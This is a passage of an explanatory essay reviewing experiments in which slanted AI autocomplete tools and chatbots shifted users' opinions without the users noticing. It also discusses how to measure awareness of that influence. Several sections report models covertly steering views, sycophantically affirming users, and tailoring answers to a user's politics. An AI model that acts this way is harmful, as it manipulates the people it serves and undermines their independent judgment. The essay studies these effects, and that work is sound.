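# Opinion Shifts That People Do Not Notice or Attribute to Their AI Assistant

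## What a person can fail to notice when an opinion shifts

AI writing assistants suggest words, sentences and whole arguments. Some favour one side of an issue, by design or by accident, and this slant can shift their users' opinions. *Co-Writing with Opinionated Language Models Affects Users' Views* (Jakesch, Bhat and colleagues, 2023) describes an experiment with 1,506 people in which a slanted assistant changed the answers its users later gave in a survey about social media. A user may notice only some of this influence, or none of it. The obvious way to measure it is to ask people about it, but each thing they miss makes their answers to a different question unreliable.

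### Four separate failures

Ruth, an invented user, sits on a school's parents' council and has to write a page for its newsletter on whether the district should keep standardised tests. Before she starts, she answers four survey questions on the subject, each on a scale from 1 (strongly against the tests) to 5 (strongly in favour), and her answers average 3.0. She then writes the page with an autocomplete tool that suggests endings for her sentences, most of them favourable to testing. She accepts some, rewrites others and ignores the rest. Afterwards she answers the same four questions and averages 3.5, because two of her answers have gone up by one step. Since Ruth is invented, we can stipulate that she would still have averaged 3.0 without the tool, which nobody could observe in a real person.

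Ruth can go wrong about this in four ways. She may not notice that the assistant's suggestions are slanted, and take them for a fair sample of what there is to say. She may not notice that her opinion has changed, and believe she still thinks what she thought that morning. She may know that she now views the tests more favorably, but attribute this to having thought the matter through rather than to the assistant. Or she may misremember her earlier view, and tell an interviewer that she used to be at 2.

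These failures often occur together. Misremembering can cause a person to miss the change, since someone who recalls having been at 3.5 all along sees no difference. But Ruth could also make any one of these mistakes without the others.

| Ruth's only failure | What she would say | What would correct her |
|---|---|---|
| Not noticing the slant | "The tool gave me both sides, and its points moved me from 3 to 3.5." | A log of the suggestions, sorted by the side each one favours |
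| Not noticing the change | "It pushes testing, and I suppose it works on me as on everyone. But I was at 3 and I don't feel any different." | Her answers from before and after |
| Not attributing the change | "The tool was biased, so I discounted it. I went from 3 to 3.5 by thinking." | A comparison with people who wrote without the tool |
| Misremembering the earlier view | "That biased tool took me all the way from 2 to 3.5." | Her answers from before |

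The second row needs a qualification, because a person who has noticed no change has, strictly, nothing to attribute. Ruth gets the cause right in that row only because she reasons about herself as an outsider would. Without observing any change in her own mind, she reasons that tools like this sway people, so this one has probably swayed her.

*Aligning to Illusions* (Wu, 2026) reports a similar split between kinds of noticing in a different task. Fifty people repeatedly chose the better of two AI-written answers. On a fifth of the trials, the next page showed them the answer they had rejected and presented it as their choice. Nine of them described the swapping in a questionnaire at the end, though they had not objected to any swap when it happened. The questionnaire may have given some of them the idea, but a researcher who had only the questionnaire responses would have counted all nine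 as having noticed.

### How an experiment finds a shift that nobody reports

An attitude is a person's evaluation of an issue, and an attitude scale measures it as a number between two poles. Someone torn between 3 and 4 may choose either on different days, so a half-point change like Ruth's could be random variation. Even a real change may not come from the assistant, since writing a page about testing might change a person's mind without one. "Shift" here therefore means the difference between the attitude a person holds after using the assistant and the one they would have held without it, rather than any change over time. Ruth experiences only one of these two outcomes, so neither she nor anyone else can calculate the difference.

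An experiment can estimate how much a tool shifts a group's opinions on average. Suppose 400 people write the same newsletter page, and a coin toss assigns each person either to use the slanted tool or to write alone, as part of the control group. Each group ends up with 200 people. Afterwards, the group with the tool averages 3.5 and the control group averages 3.2. Because the coin toss is unrelated to anyone's politics, schooling or stubbornness, the two groups begin alike on average, apart from chance differences. The control group's 3.2 therefore estimates what the assisted group would have scored without the tool, so the estimated average shift is 0.3 points.

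Whether chance could have produced that gap depends on how much individual answers vary. The standard deviation measures this variation, and is roughly the typical distance of a person's answer from the group's average. If it is 1.0 in both groups of 200 people, the gap between their averages has a standard error (the typical size of a gap due to chance alone) of √(1/200 + 1/200) = 0.1. The observed gap is three times as large, and chance alone would produce a gap at least that large, in either direction, about three times in a thousand.

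The effect size, d, is the gap divided by the standard deviation, which allows comparison between studies that used scales of different lengths. Here d = 0.3/1.0 = 0.3. Assuming the answers follow a bell curve, a randomly picked person from the assisted group would score above a randomly picked person from the control group about 58% of the time, compared with 50% if there were no effect.

This calculation does not depend on what people believe about their own minds, so the 0.3 stands even if all 200 assisted writers tell the interviewer that the tool made no difference to them. Many of them may be right, since the average shift would be 0.3 if everyone moved by 0.3, or if 60 people moved by a full point and the other 140 did not move. The experiment shows that the 200 denials cannot all be true, but not which of them are false.

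### Nisbett and Wilson's argument

Psychologists observed this mismatch between results and reports long before anyone wrote with an AI assistant. In *Telling More Than We Can Know*, Nisbett and Wilson (1977) argued that people may have little or no direct access to the mental processes behind their judgments. People readily explain their judgments, but on this account they do so by working out what would plausibly lead someone to such a judgment and reporting that. Sometimes they do not know that the influence was present or that their response has changed. They can also know both and fail to connect them. Ruth can hardly overlook her autocomplete tool, so she is most exposed to this last error.

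The best-known demonstration was a consumer survey. Nisbett and Wilson laid out four identical pairs of nylon stockings in a row, asked 52 passers-by which pair was of the best quality, and then asked why. People chose the right-most pair almost four times as often as the left-most. Nobody mentioned position as a reason, and when asked directly whether it could have played a part, almost everyone denied it. Because the stockings were identical, there was no reason to prefer right to left, so, as with the coin toss, the lopsided total indicates that the arrangement influenced the choices, whatever reasons individual shoppers gave.

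Nisbett and Wilson's famous study was small. They found the position effect by accident, after failing to sway people with the smell of the garments, and could only guess at its cause. They also conceded that shoppers might have denied the role of position to avoid looking silly. The preference for the right is not a general rule either. In *Right-side Bias in Choosing an Item from Identical Objects*, Nakajima, Kurokawa and Masutani studied choices in a campus cafeteria and supermarkets because people are said to favour sometimes the right and sometimes the middle.

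Nisbett ran a less famous experiment with Nancy Bellows that is more useful to someone designing a measurement. Participants read a file on a woman applying for a job as a crisis counsellor. The experimenters varied five details, among them her academic record, whether she had spilled coffee over the interviewer's desk, and whether the participant expected to meet her. Participants then rated the woman and said how each detail had affected each rating. Their reports were nearly perfect for her intelligence, correlating 0.94 with the real effects, where 1 means complete agreement and 0 means none. The correlation was −0.31 for how much they liked her, 0.14 for her sympathy for clients and 0.11 for her flexibility.

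A separate group, which never saw the file, guessed how such details would affect a person's ratings. These outsiders did about as well as the participants on every rating, and scored 0.98 on intelligence. Nisbett and Wilson concluded that the participants had been right about intelligence because everyone knows what is supposed to count as a sign of it. They therefore set a stricter test, under which a correct report shows awareness only if it is more accurate than the guess of an outsider who knows the general situation.

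The same account predicts that people will name the real cause correctly when it comes to mind easily and sounds plausible, and when few other plausible causes come to mind. Ruth therefore seems unlikely to name the autocomplete tool. It sounds like a poor reason for holding a view on school policy, and she has many better-sounding ones, such as her own schooldays or her children's.

### The replies

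Nisbett and Wilson said they had chosen situations in which they expected people to be wrong. They added that their own predictions about what would influence people were no more accurate than the participants' reports, but cases chosen this way still cannot show how often people err in general. In 1978 Smith and Miller argued more broadly that Nisbett and Wilson's claim was worded so that no evidence could refute it, and that it defined causes in a way that ruled out people's access to them from the start. They also objected to the statistical tests, and when they reanalysed the job-applicant experiment, they found clear evidence that participants had access to their own reasons. They recommended studying under what conditions people have such access rather than whether they have it.

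Johansson, Hall and colleagues (2006) write in *How something can be said about telling more than we can know* that the empirical debate soon stalled, and they quote the psychologist Peter White's 1987 verdict that the original proposal was "at present untestable". White had proposed that people report causes more accurately when they remember the events of the process well, but a reanalysis of data from his experiments in *A constructive replication of White's alleged refutation of Nisbett and Wilson* (1987) found no sign of this.

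The strongest recent evidence for self-knowledge comes from *Introspective access to value-based multi-attribute choice processes*. Participants made 100 choices between two homes to rent, or between two films, with nine attributes of each option laid out in a table. They then stated how much weight they had given each attribute, and the researchers compared these answers with the weights that a statistical model estimated from the choices. The average correlation was 0.80 and 0.86 in the two studies of homes and 0.57 in the study of films. When asked to predict the result for homes, 147 decision scientists expected a correlation of 0.44 on average. The study also met the test that Nisbett and Wilson had set, because participants described their own weights more accurately than observers who saw their choices and earned a bonus for accuracy.

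So people do report some causes correctly, and better than an outsider could. It is unclear how far this applies to Ruth, because the participants had every attribute in front of them in a labelled table and had been told to pay attention to how they were choosing. The researchers think it plausible that influences are harder to detect when a situation presents them less explicitly. They leave for future work a test of whether people can report the effect of something subtle that alters their choices, such as a visual cue. A slanted suggestion in the middle of a sentence seems closer to that untested case than to the table. Participants' accuracy also ranged from near perfect to worse than chance, and questionnaires about how much insight they believed they had did not predict it, so an interviewer could infer very little from Ruth's confidence that she knows her own mind.

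Whether people report an influence also depends on how the question is worded. In another of Nisbett and Wilson's experiments, 81 students memorised word pairs, some of which were meant to prompt particular answers later. For example, learning "ocean-moon" made a student more likely to name Tide when asked for a detergent. Such pairs doubled the rate of the expected answers, from 10% to 20%. An open question about why they had given an answer missed this influence, as the students almost never mentioned the word pairs. When asked specifically about the pairs, about a third said that these had probably had an effect, but they were not reliably the students who had been affected. For some words nobody reported an influence, and for others more than twice as many students reported one as had actually been influenced, which suggests that a specific question can lead people to report an influence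 they did not feel.

*Telling Just What We Know* (2025), a philosophical reply, argues that sceptics have misread the stockings case by confusing the causes of a decision with the process of deciding. A shopper may know how she chose without knowing what influenced her choice. This argument may defend introspection as a source of knowledge about deliberation, but it does not help a researcher who wants to know whether an assistant changed someone's opinion, because that is a question about causes.

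### Unnoticed and mistaken are different things

Nothing so far implies that Ruth is wrong about standardised tests. The tool may have suggested that tests identify able pupils whom teachers overlook. If that is true and new to her, moving half a point is reasonable. She may well forget by the weekend where she read the argument, as people forget where they learned most of what they know, but that doesn't make the argument weaker.

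Ruth's difficulty is that she can't weigh arguments she wasn't shown. In *Reactive Writers* (2026), a study of people composing with an opinionated autocomplete assistant, participants accepted only ideas they agreed with, but they could judge only the ideas the assistant showed them. Suppose there are five sound arguments for the tests and five against, and Ruth's tool supplies four for and one against, moving her half a point up the scale. She could weigh all five correctly and still finish higher than she would have after hearing all ten. But if she had spent the previous year reading only opponents of testing, the same half-point shift might leave her closer to where all ten would have put her.

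## Experiments showing that slanted writing assistants shift opinions

Ruth's half-point shift is fictional, but researchers have measured similar shifts in real people. Two studies, from 2023 and 2026, gave people an autocomplete tool with a hidden slant and compared their later opinions with those of people who wrote alone. The studies share some authors, so independent support comes mainly from experiments with slanted chatbots. Most of these also find that attitudes shift, though several comparisons show no effect.

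### The 2023 experiment

Jakesch and colleagues showed 1,506 American adults a mock-up of a Reddit discussion and asked them to reply, in at least five sentences, on whether social media is good for society. They chose this question because it is easy to discuss and not so controversial that entrenched views get in the way. They randomly assigned 507 people to a control group that wrote without an assistant, 508 to write with an assistant that favoured social media, and 491 to write with one that opposed it.

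The assistant resembled the sentence completion in an email program. Whenever a writer paused for 750 milliseconds, it sent the text so far to GPT-3, a language model made by OpenAI. About 1.5 seconds after the pause, a suggested continuation began to appear, letter by letter. The writer could accept it word by word with the tab key, ask for a different one, or keep typing.

The program slanted GPT-3's suggestions by adding instructions that the writers never saw. The first, placed before the writer's text, told GPT-3 to explain why social media is good (or bad) for society. In early trials this was not enough, because GPT-3's suggestions followed any writer who argued strongly for the other side. The researchers therefore had the program repeat which side to take in a second instruction, just before the writer's latest sentence. They then had people rate a sample of the suggestions. The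 intended side was supported by 86% of the complete sentences GPT-3 suggested and 62% of the suggestions that finished a sentence the writer had begun.

A separate group of 500 people then judged the participants' writing, sentence by sentence. In the control group, 28% of sentences argued that social media is good for society and 38% that it is bad. In a logistic regression, participants with the favourable assistant had 2.04 times the control group's odds of arguing that it is good, and those with the critical assistant had 2.0 times the control group's odds of arguing that it is bad. The odds are the share of sentences making a claim divided by the share not making it, so doubling them would raise 28% to about 44%, not 56%.

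After the writing task, participants answered a survey whose main question was whether social media is, overall, good for society. In the control group, 35% said yes, compared with 45% of those who had used the favourable assistant, an effect size of d = 0.22. The critical assistant shifted answers in the opposite direction by d = 0.19. With about 500 people in each group, the standard error of each effect size is about 0.06, so the true effects could plausibly be as small as 0.1 or as large as 0.3.

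The two groups given assistants with opposite slants moved in opposite directions from the control group, which makes this result more convincing. If having any assistant made people more positive about technology, or more careless in answering surveys, both groups should have moved in the same direction.

Participants might also have guessed what the researchers hoped to find and answered accordingly. To make this less likely, the researchers did not ask the main question directly after the writing task. When they asked participants what the study was about, only about 14% mentioned the assistant's effect on opinions.

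### Did people just press the tab key?

Most participants did not simply accept whatever the assistant offered, even though they earned $1.50 for a task that took about six minutes on average and so had a reason to finish quickly. On average, participants wrote 63% of their sentences entirely themselves and about 25% jointly with the assistant, and accepted 11.5% whole. About one in four accepted nothing, while one in ten let the assistant write more than three quarters of the post.

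Accepting suggestions in a hurry contributed to the effect on the writing but cannot account for all of it. Jakesch and colleagues scored each post from −1 (social media is bad) to 1 (social media is good) and found that the assisted groups differed from the control group by 0.29 on average (d = 0.5). The difference was 0.38 among people who finished in under 160 seconds and 0.20 (d = 0.34) among those who took four to six minutes.

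This check has two weaknesses. People chose how long to spend writing, and the suggestions may have affected that choice, so the slow writers in the three groups may have differed from the start. The check also covers only what people wrote, not the opinions they later reported.

The distinction matters because the writing moved more than twice as far as the survey answers, so judging an assistant's influence by its users' posts would have overestimated the change in their opinions. Several newer studies measure only the writing and don't show whether the writers changed their minds. *How LLMs Distort Our Written Language* (Abdulhai, White and colleagues, 2026) reports a user study in which extensive use of a language model led to nearly 70% more essays that took no side on the question. *How AI Writing Assistance Distorts Perceptions of AI Users and Their Opinions* (2026) examines how AI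 help changes the stance that readers see in a text, using political paragraphs that 2,939 people wrote with and without one of three leading models.

### The 2026 experiments

Williams-Ceci, Jakesch and colleagues studied the question again in *Biased AI writing assistants shift users' attitudes on societal issues* (Science Advances, March 2026). Four of the six researchers had worked on the 2023 study. Press coverage describes two experiments, most fully in Dolan's *AI autocomplete suggestions covertly change how users think about important topics* (2026).

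In the first experiment, 1,485 people each wrote a short essay on standardised testing in education, the same subject as Ruth's newsletter page. Some wrote alone. Others received suggestions of about 24 words each from GPT-3.5, which the researchers had instructed to favour the tests. A third group had no autocomplete but read a fixed list of the model's arguments before writing. Everyone then filled in a survey, which included questions on unrelated topics to disguise its purpose.

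Science News Explores' *Sneaky* reports that people rated their agreement with the essay prompt from 1 (disagree) to 5 (fully agree), with 3 meaning unsure. Dolan reports that the people with autocomplete ended up nearly half a point closer to the assistant's side than those who wrote alone. Half a point is an effect size of 0.5 if the standard deviation of the answers is 1.0, and 0.33 if it is 1.5. Either would be larger than the effect found in 2023, but the topic, survey questions and model all differed, so the comparison can't show that the newer model was more persuasive.

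Dolan reports that autocomplete shifted opinions more than a list of the same arguments did, which suggests that the suggestions did more than tell people things they had not known. Meeting an argument while writing seems to make it more persuasive, but it is harder to say why, because the two conditions differ in several ways. A suggestion appears mid-sentence and interrupts the writer, while a reader can skim a list in a few seconds. A stricter test would have made sure that both groups spent equally long on the arguments.

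About 30% of the people with autocomplete accepted none of its text, and Dolan reports that their opinions shifted too. Reading the suggestions may have been enough to influence them. *Reactive Writers* traced 1,291 writing sessions and found that reading suggestions and deciding whether to accept them became a central part of the work, so even someone who rejects every suggestion has read many of them.

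Still, this finding is weaker than the main one. Random assignment makes the whole assisted group comparable with the whole control group, but the people who accepted no suggestions were a self-selected part of the assisted group. Comparing them with the control group understates how far their opinions moved if they rejected the suggestions because they already disliked standardised tests, and overstates it if they did so because they already had plenty to say in favour of testing.

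The second experiment could deal with this better because the researchers recorded people's attitudes weeks before the writing task. In 2023 they had relied on people's recollections instead, because someone who has just stated an opinion may feel bound to stick to it. A gap of several weeks reduces that pressure.

In this experiment, 1,097 participants each wrote about one of four issues, with or without suggestions from GPT-4. According to Folhapress' *Em teste, sugestões de IA em texto influenciam opinião de autores* (2026), the assistant opposed the death penalty and letting convicted felons vote, and favoured genetically modified crops and fracking. It therefore leaned left on some issues and right on others. The assisted writers' attitudes moved from their baselines toward the assistant's side, while the control group's attitudes did not change significantly.

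The size of this second shift is less clear. Dolan reports nearly half a point for the first experiment, whereas Science News Explores reports that figure for the whole study. Scientific American's *AI autocomplete doesn’t just change how you write* reports that attitudes ended up closer to the assistant's position across all the topics.

Folhapress reports that people who began with extreme opinions also shifted significantly, although the researchers suspect that the influence may be weaker on issues tied to identity or morality. Anyone who repeats this analysis should compare these people with equally extreme members of the control group. Someone who first answers 5, the highest option, can only give the same answer or a lower one later, so some will seem to become more moderate whatever the assistant does.

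Most participants considered the suggestions balanced, and warning them about the slant did not reduce the shift in their opinions. However, *Perceived Political Bias in LLMs Reduces Persuasive Abilities* (2026) found that such warnings did weaken a chatbot's influence in conversation.

### Chatbots with a political slant

An autocomplete tool suggests words as its user writes, while a chatbot answers questions and gives advice. If slanted versions of both shift opinions, the effect doesn't depend on one interface or one research team.

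Fisher, Feng and colleagues (2024), in *Biased LLMs can Influence Political Decision-Making*, recruited 299 Americans, half of them Democrats and half Republicans. Each talked to a version of GPT-3.5 that the researchers had secretly instructed to be liberal, conservative or neutral. In one task, participants gave their opinions on two political topics, asked the chatbot about them, and gave their opinions again. The researchers chose obscure topics, such as covenant marriage (a form of marriage that is harder to dissolve), so that few people would already have firm views.

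The table shows how opinions changed among people with a slanted chatbot, compared with people of the same party who had the neutral one.

| Topic usually supported by | Participants | Liberal chatbot | Conservative chatbot |
|---|---|---|---|
| Conservatives | Democrats | Moved to the liberal side | Moved to the conservative side |
| Conservatives | Republicans | Moved to the liberal side | No significant difference |
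| Liberals | Democrats | No significant difference | Moved to the conservative side |
| Liberals | Republicans | No significant difference | Moved to the conservative side |

Five of the eight comparisons showed a shift. Four of the comparisons paired participants with a chatbot of the opposite leaning, and participants moved toward the chatbot's side in three of those.

Fisher and colleagues suggest that the conservative chatbot had no measurable effect on Republicans on conservative topics because they already agreed with it and had little room to agree more. On the liberal topics, they think the effect was missing because the neutral chatbot also moved people of both parties toward the liberal side, and the liberal chatbot moved people no further than the neutral one did.

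The second explanation affects the choice of control group. If the neutral and liberal chatbots each shift their users' opinions by 0.4 points relative to people who never used a chatbot, comparing the two groups of users will show no difference. Researchers need a control group without an assistant to measure the whole shift, because a comparison with the neutral chatbot measures only what the slant adds.

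In a second task, participants played a mayor dividing leftover funds among four areas, and revised their budgets after getting the chatbot's feedback. Democrats who used the conservative chatbot cut education by an average of 5.7 percentage points and raised spending on veterans by 5.5. Republicans who used the liberal chatbot raised education by 5.0 points and cut public safety by 6.6. Nearly half the participants asked the chatbot for its opinion during this task, so these figures partly reflect people taking advice they had asked for.

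*Contaminated Collaboration* (2026) describes a 2023 study of German-language writing help in which students' texts showed no gender bias. Reviews sometimes count this result as evidence against the effects of slanted assistants, but it is weak evidence because the assistant's suggestions had no measurable bias to pass on. A null result is informative only if someone has checked, as Jakesch and colleagues did, that the assistant was slanted.

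### Chatbots that agree with everyone

A sycophantic chatbot flatters its users and agrees with them, so it favours gun control when talking to a supporter and opposes it when talking to an opponent. Averaging across all users can therefore hide the shifts in their opinions. If 100 supporters move from 4 to 4.3 on a five-point scale and 100 opponents move from 2 to 1.7, the overall average stays at 3.0.

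In *Sycophantic AI increases attitude extremity and overconfidence*, Rathje and colleagues measured how extreme people's attitudes were in three experiments with a total of 3,285 participants. In the first, as Hedrih (2026) describes in *Sycophantic chatbots inflate people’s perceptions that they are “better than average”*, 1,083 people rated their agreement with gun control, and their certainty, before and after a short conversation with GPT-4o. The chatbot either affirmed their views, questioned them or had no special instructions, while a control group talked to it about owning cats and dogs. The second experiment used GPT-5 and three other political issues, and the third used GPT-5, Claude and Gemini.

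The sycophantic chatbots made users' attitudes more extreme and more certain, and the disagreeable ones made them less so. The third experiment separated the effect of supplying facts for the user's side from the effect of offering validation. The one-sided facts accounted for most of the change in attitudes, while validation mainly made the conversation more enjoyable. The work was a preprint that had not been peer reviewed when Hedrih described it in January 2026.

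AI models can also shift how people judge their own conduct. *Sycophantic AI decreases prosocial intentions and promotes dependence* reports three experiments with 2,405 people, in which a single interaction with a sycophantic model made participants more convinced that they were in the right in a conflict with someone else.

In *Mind the Accuracy-Approval Gap*, Naveed and Fain (2026) found no significant difference in how often people changed their opinions after talking to different versions of GPT-5.4-mini. They had 200 people discuss content moderation, the four-day week and single-use plastics with one of four versions. One was told to prioritize accuracy over agreement, two were sycophantic to different degrees, and one had no special instructions. However, people who talked to the version told to prioritize accuracy were more likely to lose confidence than those who talked to the one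 with no special instructions.

This is weak evidence that sycophancy has no effect. Each version had only about 50 users. With two groups of that size, the standard error of an effect size is about 0.2, as large as the effect in the 2023 autocomplete experiment, although asking each person about three topics helps somewhat. The study also measured how often opinions changed, not in which direction. Every participant talked to an AI about the topic, so the study could not detect a shift that all four versions produced. The uninstructed version was fairly sycophantic, agreeing with users' stated views 71.7% of the time on one benchmark, against 54.8% for the accuracy-focused version.

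### Weaker slants and current models

The autocomplete experiments used strong slants because the researchers wanted to know whether such influence was possible at all. Jakesch and colleagues expect most assistants in everyday use to be less slanted. They also point out that their participants used an assistant only once, while people use real assistants repeatedly, which might add to the effect.

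Neither study shows how long the shift lasts, since both measured it shortly after a single session. Jakesch and colleagues thought the change in their participants was probably temporary. They recruited those participants through Prolific, a website for paid research studies, and 57% had at least a bachelor's degree, so other people's opinions might shift more or less.

The experiments also used GPT-3, GPT-3.5 and GPT-4, which are well behind the assistants available in 2026. A newer model may write more persuasive suggestions or have a weaker slant of its own. Research on newer models partly addresses these possibilities.

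Writing assistants may be slanted without anyone intending it. In *AI-Mediated Communication Can Steer Collective Opinion* (2026), Tsirtsis, Rawal and colleagues gave nine models, including OpenAI's gpt-5.6-luna, human-written arguments and posts on contested topics and had them draft or improve social media posts. According to the Oxford Internet Institute's summary, *AI-powered social media can subtly manipulate opinion at scale, new study finds*, the models changed the direction of posts even when instructed to preserve the meaning. Several shifted posts in the same direction, for example toward gun control and against the death penalty. The study used simulations to estimate the effect on public opinion, so it does not show that any real user changed their mind.

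The slant can also depend on who is asking. *Auditing Political Alignment in LLM Assistants* (2026) used simulated users who revealed their politics in small talk before asking about issues such as abortion. GPT consistently adapted its answers to the user, Gemma almost always declined to take a position, and Grok accommodated conservatives but gave liberals centrist answers. An assistant that adapts as GPT did would be more likely to push its users apart than to move them all in one direction, so a study of its influence would need to record each person's initial views.

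Newer models also shift attitudes when researchers tell them to argue for a policy. In *Benchmarking Political Persuasion Risks Across Frontier Large Language Models* (2026), Claude Sonnet 4.5 had the largest effect and Grok 4 the smallest, with GPT-5 and Gemini 3 in between. However, these models were persuading openly, which is quite different from offering a slanted suggestion in the middle of a sentence.

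Models can also shift attitudes without such instructions. In *Hidden Persuaders* (2024), American voters talked with three models that favoured Joe Biden without being prompted to, and 24% of the initially neutral participants came to support him. The study could not separate the effect of the models' political leaning from that of their other characteristics.

*DeliberationBench* (Hewitt, Kroner Dale and de Font-Reaulx, 2026) is the largest of these studies. In it, 4,088 Americans each talked to one of six models, including GPT-5, Claude Sonnet 4 and Grok 4. Three quarters discussed policy proposals, and the rest formed a control group that discussed travel. The policy conversations shifted people's views significantly relative to the control group, and by similar amounts for all six models. The shifts were smaller than in earlier research that told models to persuade. On a scale from 0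 to 10, individual answers on US political issues changed by 0.94 points on average, but that figure ignores direction and includes random variation, so it is not an estimate of the shift the conversations caused.

These changes tended to go in the same direction as those in deliberative polls, where citizens read balanced material, question experts and discuss an issue with one another. Hewitt and colleagues take this as a sign that the influence was broadly beneficial, but note that a similar outcome does not prove a similar process.

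None of these newer studies measures the attitudes of people using an autocomplete tool that has only a current model's own, unprompted slant. Such an experiment would probably need more participants than the 2023 one, because a weaker slant is likely to have a smaller effect, and detecting an effect half the size takes about four times as many people.

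## Asking users whether the assistant influenced them

Both co-writing experiments found a shift in opinion by comparing groups, not by relying on participants' own accounts of whether they were influenced. The researchers also asked participants about this influence, and most users of a slanted assistant called its suggestions balanced and did not think it had influenced them. These answers don't establish that the assistant shifted people's opinions without their knowledge, partly because of how the questions were worded and partly because one cannot tell from an average shift whose opinions changed.

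### What the users answered

Jakesch and colleagues asked the roughly 1,000 people who had used an assistant to rate a series of statements about it on a five-point scale from "strongly agree" to "strongly disagree". One statement was that the suggestions "were reasonable and balanced", and another was that the assistant "inspired or changed my thinking and argument".

| Answer | Users whose view the assistant shared | Users whose view it opposed |
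|---|---|---|
| The suggestions were not balanced and reasonable | 10% | 30% |
| The assistant inspired or changed my thinking and argument | 34% | About 20% |

Even in the opposed group, more than half agreed that the suggestions were balanced and reasonable, and only 15% thought the assistant lacked knowledge or expertise.

In the table, users who agreed with the assistant were less likely to notice its slant but more likely to say it had affected them. They also accepted more of its suggestions, and may have been thinking of those when they said so. A supporter of social media who borrows a point about keeping in touch with distant relatives can truthfully say that the assistant inspired her argument, even if her opinion has not changed.

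The division into two groups is uncertain. The researchers sorted people by what they said at the end of the study about their view before the task, and using the assistant had shifted those answers too, by 14% of a standard deviation. A mild critic of social media might have been persuaded by an assistant that favoured it, noticed nothing, and then remembered having been a supporter all along. She would be counted as someone whose view the assistant shared. Cases like hers would make that group look less observant, and the opposed group more observant, than if people's views had been recorded before the task.

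The answers in the 2026 experiments were similar. Science News' *AI auto-complete may subtly shape views on social issues* reports that roughly three-quarters of the people with a slanted assistant called its suggestions "reasonable and balanced". Most also rejected the idea that it had influenced their thinking or arguments, according to Dolan. *Bias in AI Autocomplete Suggestions Leads to Attitude Shift on Societal Issues*, the researchers' summary of an earlier version, reports that a majority were unaware of the bias and its influence.

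Scientific American goes further and reports that people tended not to notice that their thinking had changed. Answers about balance and influence can't support that claim, because someone who knows her opinion has changed can still deny that the assistant influenced her, as Ruth does when she credits her own thinking.

### What the questions measure

Psychologists have argued for decades about how to show that a person is unaware of something. *Unconscious influences on decision making*, a 2014 review by Newell and Shanks, sets out four criteria for a test of awareness: reliability, relevance, immediacy and sensitivity. The questions in the co-writing studies do not clearly meet any of the four.

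A reliable test, in their sense, is influenced as little as possible by anything that doesn't affect the behaviour itself, such as a wish to please the experimenter. Some people tend to agree with any statement in a survey. A user with this habit will seem unaware of the assistant's slant when she agrees that it was balanced, and aware of its effect when she agrees that it influenced her. This could help explain why few of the users who shared the assistant's view noticed its slant while rather more reported an influence, but not why the users it contradicted showed the opposite pattern.

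Relevance means that the test should target the information that drives the behaviour. "Reasonable and balanced" combines two judgments, so a user who found every suggestion sensible but noticed that they all favoured the same side cannot answer correctly. If she agrees, she is counted as unaware. "Inspired or changed my thinking and argument" combines even more, since an assistant can inspire an argument without changing it, or change an argument without changing the opinion behind it. The experiments measured whether users' attitudes changed, which neither statement covers.

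The criterion of immediacy requires the test to come as soon as possible after the behaviour, before people forget. Jakesch and colleagues asked about the assistant after the opinion survey, when the suggestions were no longer on the screen. They had good reason to wait, because asking whether the suggestions were balanced hints that they might not have been, and that hint could alter the opinions people report. A researcher could avoid choosing between the two problems by giving a random half of participants the awareness questions before the opinion survey.

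A sensitive test of whether people noticed an assistant's influence gives them cues as good as the ones they had when it influenced them. A writer's opinion can respond to a suggestion while she is looking at it, but if she is asked later whether the suggestions were balanced, she has to recall a dozen of them and count how many favoured each side. It would be fairer to show her a sample of the suggestions again and ask which side each one favours.

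The 2023 experiment also had no group with a neutral assistant, so nobody knows how many users would have called a balanced assistant unbalanced. If 25% of users say that a slanted tool is unbalanced, but 15% say the same about a tool whose suggestions are evenly split, some of the 25% must be guessing or dislike being interrupted. If people who can't tell call any tool unbalanced 15% of the time, the share who detected the slant would be (0.25 − 0.15)/(1 − 0.15), or about 12%.

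These weaknesses matter more than they would in an ordinary survey, because a claim of unawareness rests on failing to find awareness. Uhlmann discusses this difficulty in *The Problem of the Null in the Verification of Unconscious Cognition*, a commentary on the review. A question too blunt to detect awareness can produce the same result as a public that has none. In another commentary, Sher and Winkielman (2014) point out that such studies are only as compelling as their awareness measures, and that measures failing the four criteria are common. They add that the field has perverse incentives. One possible incentive is that a worse awareness test can make a finding look more striking.

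Ruth's interviewer could do better by asking separate questions whose answers can be checked. The interviewer can compare her answer to "Of the suggestions you saw, how many in ten favoured keeping the tests?" with the log, and her answer to "Has your own view of the tests changed since this morning, and in which direction?" with her recorded answers. Nobody can check whether the tool caused the change for Ruth alone, but researchers can compare the average of many people's answers to that question with the difference between an assisted group and a control group.

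### The same average from different people

Better questions alone would not show whether the assistant influenced people who did not notice its slant. Suppose 200 people use a slanted assistant, 50 of them notice the slant, and comparison with a control group shows an average shift of half a point. A headline might read that the assistant moved opinions by half a point although three-quarters of its users noticed nothing. Both parts are true, but readers could infer that the assistant moved the people who noticed nothing, and the figures are compatible with at least three possibilities.

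| Who moved | Shift among the 50 who noticed | Shift among the 150 who did not | Average shift |
|---|---|---|---|
| Only those who noticed | 2 points | 0 | 0.5 |
| Everyone equally | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| Only those who did not notice | 0 | 0.67 | 0.5 |

The first possibility could hold even though noticing a slant ought to make people more wary. The people who notice may be those who read the suggestions closely enough to be persuaded by a good argument. The others may have been typing too fast to take in either the slant or the arguments.

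The spread of the answers doesn't always show whether a few people moved a long way or everyone moved a little. Large shifts by a few people should scatter the answers more, but if the people who noticed were opponents who went from 2 to 4 on a five-point scale, they finished as far from the middle as they started, and the spread may look much the same as before.

Arithmetic can sometimes rule out the first possibility, that the users who noticed account for the entire shift. Let S be the average shift across all users, p the share who noticed, and m the average distance between those users' starting points and the end of the scale. The users who did not notice must have moved by at least (S − pm)/(1 − p) on average. In the example, if those who noticed began at 3 and could rise by at most two points, the minimum is (0.5 − 0.25 × 2)/0.75 = 0, so those who noticed could account for the entire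 shift. If only 10% had noticed, the minimum would be (0.5 − 0.1 × 2)/0.9, or a third of a point. The calculation requires recorded baselines to establish m, and a reliable count of who noticed.

The published figures don't pass this test. In the 2023 experiment, the favourable assistant raised the share of people who called social media good for society by ten percentage points. Between 10% and 30% of users noticed an imbalance, depending on their own view, so those users could in principle account for the whole increase. The 2026 figures are close to the invented ones, since about three-quarters of users called the suggestions balanced and the shift was nearly half a point. I doubt that only users who noticed the slant changed their views, but the group figures alone don't rule it out.

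### Comparing users who noticed with users who did not

Even with the full data, comparing the shift among assisted users who noticed the slant with the shift among those who did not would not settle the matter. Noticing the slant, like accepting suggestions, was not randomly assigned, and the two groups differ in other ways.

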